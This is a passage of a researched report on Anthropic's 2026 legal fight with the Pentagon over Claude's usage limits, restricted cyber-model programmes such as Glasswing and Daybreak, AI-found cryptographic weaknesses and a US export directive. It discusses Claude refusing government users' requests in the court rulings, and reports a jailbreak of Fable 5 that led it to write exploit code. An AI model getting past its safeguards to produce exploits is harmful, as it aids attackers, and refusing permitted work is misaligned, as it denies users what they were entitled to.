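Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this more lenient standard did not apply, since a customer cannot normally forbid other companies from doing business with a supplier it dislikes. She added that the government would have lost under that standard too.

Lin's second ground was due process. The government normally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for public contracts. She relied on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

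Giving Anthropic a chance to respond could have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic could have explained in a letter that it has no access to the models once it delivers them. Michael repeated his claim in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later.

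The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future model. This worry is more serious because nobody can fully inspect the inside of a large model. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such a flaw. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Lin therefore saw no emergency that would excuse acting without notice.

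Lin's third ground was that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress was worried about enemies who secretly tamper with equipment, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions refer to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its terms openly. Lin reasoned that if stubbornness in a negotiation were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress put on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

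She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He said his office had taken over the task for AI in a reorganisation, though the regulations had not changed. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not discuss any.

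However, Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and choose any other supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit heard the other case on 19 May. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, focused on how hard Claude is to predict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

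They divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk the 2018 law covers, whether the department used the model itself or a contractor did. Katsas gave three reasons:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent.
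- These restrictions had, more than once, stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had recently arisen over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped to resolve them. The dispute over the military operation consisted of one executive's remark to a software vendor. Lin wanted some reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product, while Katsas thought it was enough that the Pentagon could not be confident the product would follow instructions.

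The wording of the two laws partly explains this difference. "Any person" covers a loyal American company more easily than "an adversary" does, and "manipulate" sounds less hostile than "subvert". A model that refuses a lawful order does, in a sense, deny its user a function. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Before the ruling, the legal journal Just Security had published an argument that Anthropic met neither law's definition.

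The wording cannot explain the disagreement about the Constitution. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The ultimatum is good evidence for this view, because Hegseth delivered it in a private meeting two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract term. Michael's memo is good evidence for Lin's view, because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. Most likely, the refusal started the conflict and the publicity made the punishment harsher. The two measures that Lin alone reviewed, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commerce, contain the harshest language and go furthest beyond the contract.

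The majority found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. The law allows notice to come after the exclusion if the matter is urgent. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the Pentagon could accept the risk for that long, it is hard to see why it had no time to notify Anthropic first.

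On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier decisions. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed the petition in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

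### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The government's strongest argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI, not about Anthropic's motives. The elected president and Congress determine what the military may lawfully do. If a company run by unelected executives can forbid a lawful use of a technology the military depends on, it takes over a decision that belongs to officials whom voters can remove. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from OpenAI and Google employees and another from retired senior officers.

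AFPI also argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. For example, a ship's defence system might use Claude to decide which incoming missiles to shoot down when they are approaching faster than the crew can react. An officer who has to phone Anthropic for an exception may not have time, and a model trained to avoid autonomous killing might delay firing even if the company agreed. The limits are also open to interpretation, and Anthropic might disagree with the Pentagon about when incidental collection of Americans' messages becomes mass surveillance.

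If a military used several suppliers, each with its own moral rules, commanders would have to remember which requests each model refuses. The military could therefore reasonably decide to buy only models without such rules.

Anthropic's supporters can accept nearly all of this and still object to what the government did. A supplier can veto uses of only its own product, and a buyer who cannot agree terms with it normally goes elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon turned to a rarely used law instead of the ordinary ways of ending a contract.

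The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also undermines the government's position, though perhaps less than Lin thought. She considered it inconsistent to call a company both essential to national security and a danger to it. But a military can need a product and distrust the people who sell it, which reasonably describes the Pentagon's attitude in February. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain, because he was close to signing a new contract with a company he had called an "unacceptable national security threat" two days before.

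The government's best answer is that ending its own contracts would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military. Lin replied that Michael never raised this problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules provide ways to deal with subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have required contractors to use only models licensed for all lawful purposes on its projects. That would have kept Anthropic's restrictions out of military systems without labelling the company a potential saboteur.

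The argument about contractors therefore justifies, at most, keeping Claude out of work done for the military. It does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a boot manufacturer should. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic.

### What a refusal can cost a developer

The two rulings can stand together for now, because neither court has to follow the other. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In late November 2026 the position was as follows:

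| Measure against Anthropic | Whom it affected | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin found that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on commerce | Any company doing business with the military | Lin found that it had no legal basis |
| § 3252 designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
| § 4713 designation | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

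A developer that rejects the Pentagon's terms can therefore expect to lose more than the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also keep the developer's models out of other companies' military work, without having to show that the developer meant any harm. Lin's ruling protects the developer's other business, including sales to civilian agencies and defence contractors' private dealings with it, if the government targets that business to punish criticism.

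The protection in Lin's ruling depends heavily on whether the developer spoke publicly. A developer that argued its case in public, as Anthropic did, can claim retaliation, but one that turned down the same terms in a private meeting would have a much weaker claim and would have to rely on the limits of the procurement laws and the right to notice. Speaking out also carries a risk, because the Pentagon treated Anthropic's public statements as evidence that it could not trust the company.

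The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to other developers. Katsas started from the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into its model, but every major commercial model refuses some requests. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's safeguards, so it has no reason to call them a risk today, but a future secretary who fell out with the company could do so. Heads of other agencies can also use § 4713. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar warning from Anthropic that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

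Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had large commercial sales and Lin's injunction came within a month. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A young company that depended on government sales might have gone out of business before a judge heard its case, but more likely it would have agreed to unrestricted military use.

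Anthropic's refusal also had a limited effect on what the military can do. The company kept its two limits, but the Pentagon can use other suppliers, and at least one, Google, has reportedly accepted "all lawful use". If Anthropic is right that current models are too unreliable to choose whom to kill, its refusal prevents that use only where the military would have used Claude.

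## Project Glasswing and Daybreak: developers choose who gets a restricted model

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how one customer could use Claude. In April 2026, with both lawsuits pending, the company also limited who could use its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. Both companies choose their own partners, although the US government has since gained a say in who gets some models.

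### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its skill with code, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the mistakes in it. By the launch, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A description of such a flaw would help a thief exploit it as much as it would help a bank's engineers repair it.

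Anthropic wrote at the time that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The company published a 244-page model card describing what Mythos Preview could do. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without putting the model on sale.

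Two months later the model was still restricted. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release would need safeguards that stop attackers without hindering defenders, and that no developer Anthropic knew of had them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore only gain time, and how useful that time was depended on who got to use the model.

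### Glasswing's partners and terms

Anthropic lists eleven organisations that joined at the launch on 7 April: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three hardware companies (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), three networking and security firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. Some came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

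Anthropic's published criterion for choosing partners is how much damage an attack on their software could do. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The figure describes the partners it chose and is not a minimum for entry. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate or how it chose between organisations that both qualified.

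New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not list. Neither the launch page nor the June announcement names the person or committee that chooses partners, or mentions any role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Partners pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits. Across 200 organisations, the full $100 million would average $500,000 each.

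Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing in October with its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations that test safety systems.

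Anthropic tested its safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. They blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The safeguards seem to offer little protection against misuse by teams with Red Team Access, so Anthropic depends on having vetted those teams properly.

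### How Daybreak differs

OpenAI unveiled Daybreak on 12 May. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* reported that Daybreak built on Trusted Access for Cyber, an earlier programme that reserved certain models for vetted organisations. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reported that the early partners included Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks, and that OpenAI had not announced a price. OpenAI's partner page now features 20 endorsements, so the programme has probably grown well beyond that group.

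OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of Daybreak in August. Partners in one tier, Daybreak Blue, get general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some partners also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is "less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

Glasswing began with organisations that mostly scan their own software, while OpenAI has aimed Daybreak more at security firms that protect other companies. According to the trade magazine Pipeline, the security firm keeps the access to the model and its customer receives the results. Depending on the work, the conditions can include identity checks, agreed limits on what the firm may test, logging and human oversight. A regional hospital could benefit from a restricted model without OpenAI having to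 vet it, but it would have to hire one of the approved firms.

OpenAI's selection criterion is vaguer than Anthropic's. Firms apply, "the OpenAI team" reviews their applications, and OpenAI contacts those whose "workflows are a good fit". OpenAI gives applicants no threshold for a good fit and warns that applying does not guarantee admission or access to a model.

In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*. It took a different approach with its next model, Astra, which it planned to release broadly while at first limiting only the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public can then use the model for other work, but this approach depends on safeguards that can separate dangerous requests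 from ordinary ones.

### One flaw, from discovery to disclosure

wolfSSL is an open-source library that programs use to encrypt internet connections. Glasswing turned up a flaw in it that could let an attacker forge digital certificates, which browsers and other programs rely on to confirm that a server is genuine. With a forged certificate, a criminal could impersonate a bank's website. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

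Normally, the model flags a possible flaw like this one, and a reviewer checks that it is real. Anthropic then reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, so that they can write and release a fix. The flaw also gets a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that users know to update.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for 22 May, which show that maintainers had patched 97 flaws and that 88 of those had a CVE entry or similar public notice. The wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5194, was probably one of the 88.

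If maintainers do not release a fix, the finder can publish the flaw anyway after a deadline. This discourages maintainers from ignoring a report, but attackers may learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves. Starting in 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, which would include one like wolfSSL's, and to 45 for others. AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw before the deadline passes (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

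Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a service that sends reports no human has reviewed to projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). This gets warnings out sooner but leaves the maintainers to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The other nine were awaiting assessment when the security firm VulnCheck did its count (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

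### How many flaws the programme has fixed

VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Several other counts are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Number | What it counts | Who counted |
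|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws verified by Glasswing partners, April to July | Anthropic, from a survey of some partners |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that models flagged in open-source code | Anthropic |
| 6,376 | Possible flaws that outside reviewers had checked | Anthropic |
| 6,009 | Flaws those reviewers confirmed | Anthropic |
| 629 | Open-source flaws that maintainers had patched, reported in late November | Anthropic |
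| 442 | CVE entries that credit Anthropic | VulnCheck |
| 217 | Flaws marked fixed in the ledger | Anthropic's ledger, as read by VulnCheck |

The ledger lists 217 fixes, about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck instead compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because maintainers cannot fix a flaw before someone reports it to them, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) shows that most of the findings are unreviewed candidates.

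Even 4% is probably too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and VulnCheck's tally of 442 CVE entries is twice the number of fixes listed there. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's count of 629 patched out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 12%. On either figure, maintainers had yet to fix most of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had acknowledged in May that progress was now limited by checking and patching flaws rather than finding them.

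VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger includes more than 1,600 duplicates. The duplicates don't refute that figure, since a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. But their increase from only two in September does suggest that delay is risky, because attackers can find the same flaws that other researchers find independently. So far VulnCheck has identified attacks using only two of the 442 flaws.

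The largest number in the table is the hardest to check. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher than 129,000, because only some partners answered its survey. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw in its own products, the fix does not appear in Anthropic's ledger. Outsiders can therefore measure only the open-source part of the programme, and most of the benefit Anthropic claims comes from the rest.

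### Who gets a head start

Four of Glasswing's 11 launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, own shares in Anthropic. They would qualify under any sensible test of importance, since so much of the world's computing depends on them. But if a smaller applicant with commercial ties to Anthropic were accepted, an outsider could not tell whether the ties had helped.

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were early partners in both programmes. They sell security products, so they can offer customers protection that a small competitor that lacks access cannot match. Anthropic's credits reduce the cost of using the model but do not help a firm without access.

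Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had chosen about 200 partners. Open-source projects can get help without becoming partners, because Anthropic reports flaws to them directly. OpenAI has a similar project, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. More than 30 open-source projects had signed up, including curl and Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. A small company that writes private software gets none of this help unless it hires an approved security firm.

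The US government can also cut off foreign defenders' access. When export controls forced Anthropic to suspend a later model, Mythos 5, the company first restored it for "a set of US organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Each new partner also increases the risk of a leak. Glasswing partners reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or a cloud service, so Anthropic could cut off a dishonest employee or contractor once someone noticed the misuse, but it could not take back a leaked list of unfixed flaws. Partners share information with one another and use outside firms to sort through the model's findings, so many people may know about a flaw before the software's maintainers fix it.

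### Telling the US government first

A software maintainer can usually fix a flaw in the code. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to deal with, because everyone who uses the method has to switch to another one.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) concerns "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

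The companies did not name the affected methods and are keeping their techniques and the exact discovery dates secret. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop such attacks.

The public had first heard of the discoveries from the government. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed them, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice in a statement that does not mention the discoveries (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

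At least one of the eight companies, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, knew more than it could say publicly. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by its chief executive, Matthew Prince: "Yes, we were briefed on something." *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The companies' statement mentions only the US government, so allies may have depended on Washington to warn them.

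Telling a government first makes sense when no maintainer can fix the problem and the government can push thousands of organisations to act. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. No public evidence shows that it delayed the warning for this reason. However, the joint statement doesn't limit how long the companies would stay silent if the government asked them to.

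### How outsiders can judge a secret finding

The secrecy made it harder for others to respond sensibly. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) describes online speculation that common encryption methods were completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. A bank's engineers could not tell which systems to replace first.

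Experts tried to work out the answer from the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thought RSA, another widely used method, might still serve as a stopgap. Prince advised people to assume that both were affected. The guidance is weak evidence either way, because it tells operators to remove several methods, none of which was approved for those networks in the first place.

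The companies' behaviour is better evidence that the problem is serious. They brought forward their move to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. By contrast, the British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

Anthropic had been much more open with another set of results a few weeks earlier. On 16 November it gave outside cryptographers its findings on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Two weeks later it published the work, and the cryptographers released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from practical, and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Other experts could check the mathematics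 and the assessment. However, publishing those results was less risky because nobody could use them to break anything.

The type of attack also affects how easily outsiders can verify a finding. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that such an attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the method and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only saves some computation is harder to assess. Even when a computer has checked the proof, an expert has to confirm that the proof is about the right problem.

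If the December findings include a practical attack, the companies could demonstrate it without revealing how it works. A cryptographer could create a new key pair, and the companies could send back a signature forged without the private key. They would have to do this in private, because it would reveal which signature method is vulnerable. The group that assessed the lattice results has asked AI developers to work with cryptographers and share what they tried, including which systems they failed to break. A few of its members could examine the December findings under a promise of secrecy and publish only their judgement of how urgent the danger is.

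## The US government's part in choosing who gets frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners for Glasswing and Daybreak, but since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets frontier models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models early and to choose the first outside users with it. Participation is formally voluntary, but within four weeks the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had restricted a launch at the government's request.

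### Executive Order 14409

Trump had delayed an earlier version of the order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text he signed. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

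1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
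4. The developer and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August, and the public would get it after the partners. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

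Trump also set no test for who can be a trusted partner. His order gives only a purpose, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A large bank, a small water company and a security firm could all fit that description, and the order has no rule for cases where the developer wants one of them and the government objects. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so he did not intend the benefits only for large companies.

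Under another clause, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over when to release a model and that the government had no veto. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not have created a licensing system by order without a law from Congress to support it.

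The clause limits only what that section authorises, so it protects developers less than it seems to. A later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against being used for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

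The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut off everyone because it couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign nationals.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic does not explain how the government learned of the report.

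Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including one of its own smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, the directive did little to keep this ability away from foreign hackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it.

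Before the launch, Anthropic had also spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private evaluators. The model was still recalled three days after release.

### Whether access to a model is an export

A few days after the directive, Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department had sent such notices fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to foreigners from every country.

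In its letter, the department relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It did not explain how a Canadian visitor's use of Fable 5 in the United States would assist those countries' military intelligence. The department also cited a better-fitting provision of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

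The department's larger difficulty was that it had to treat access as an export. Under its regulations, a company "exports" technology when it releases it to a foreign person, even inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model weights would probably count. But an ordinary user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service the regulations don't cover.

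The department's best reply is that access would let a foreign company extract some of the technology through distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules still exclude that version from this kind of export. The comparison favours Anthropic, although distillation may now be easier than the drafters of those rules could have expected. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

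### How the controls ended

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to catch the reported technique, and found that it succeeded more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

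On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The German broadcaster DW, citing a Reuters source, reported that there were more than 100 of them, including many of the largest American companies. DW also noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

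Anthropic made four commitments in the same announcement, some of which continued existing work:

- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff;
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them;
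- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a common voluntary standard.

These commitments go further than the executive order, which doesn't call for staff or computing power and covers only cyber capabilities. They may have been a condition of getting Fable 5 back, or the government may simply have needed two weeks to check a worrying report. The government has not published its reasons for ending the controls, so outsiders can't tell how much the commitments mattered compared with the new classifier.

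Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the decision, and calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a purely personal motive.

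### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave a preview to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That could mean that OpenAI chose the partners itself and only told officials who they were. But O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve the customers, and OpenAI's complaints suggest that the government had more than a right to be told. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and Altman wrote that he didn't mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers".

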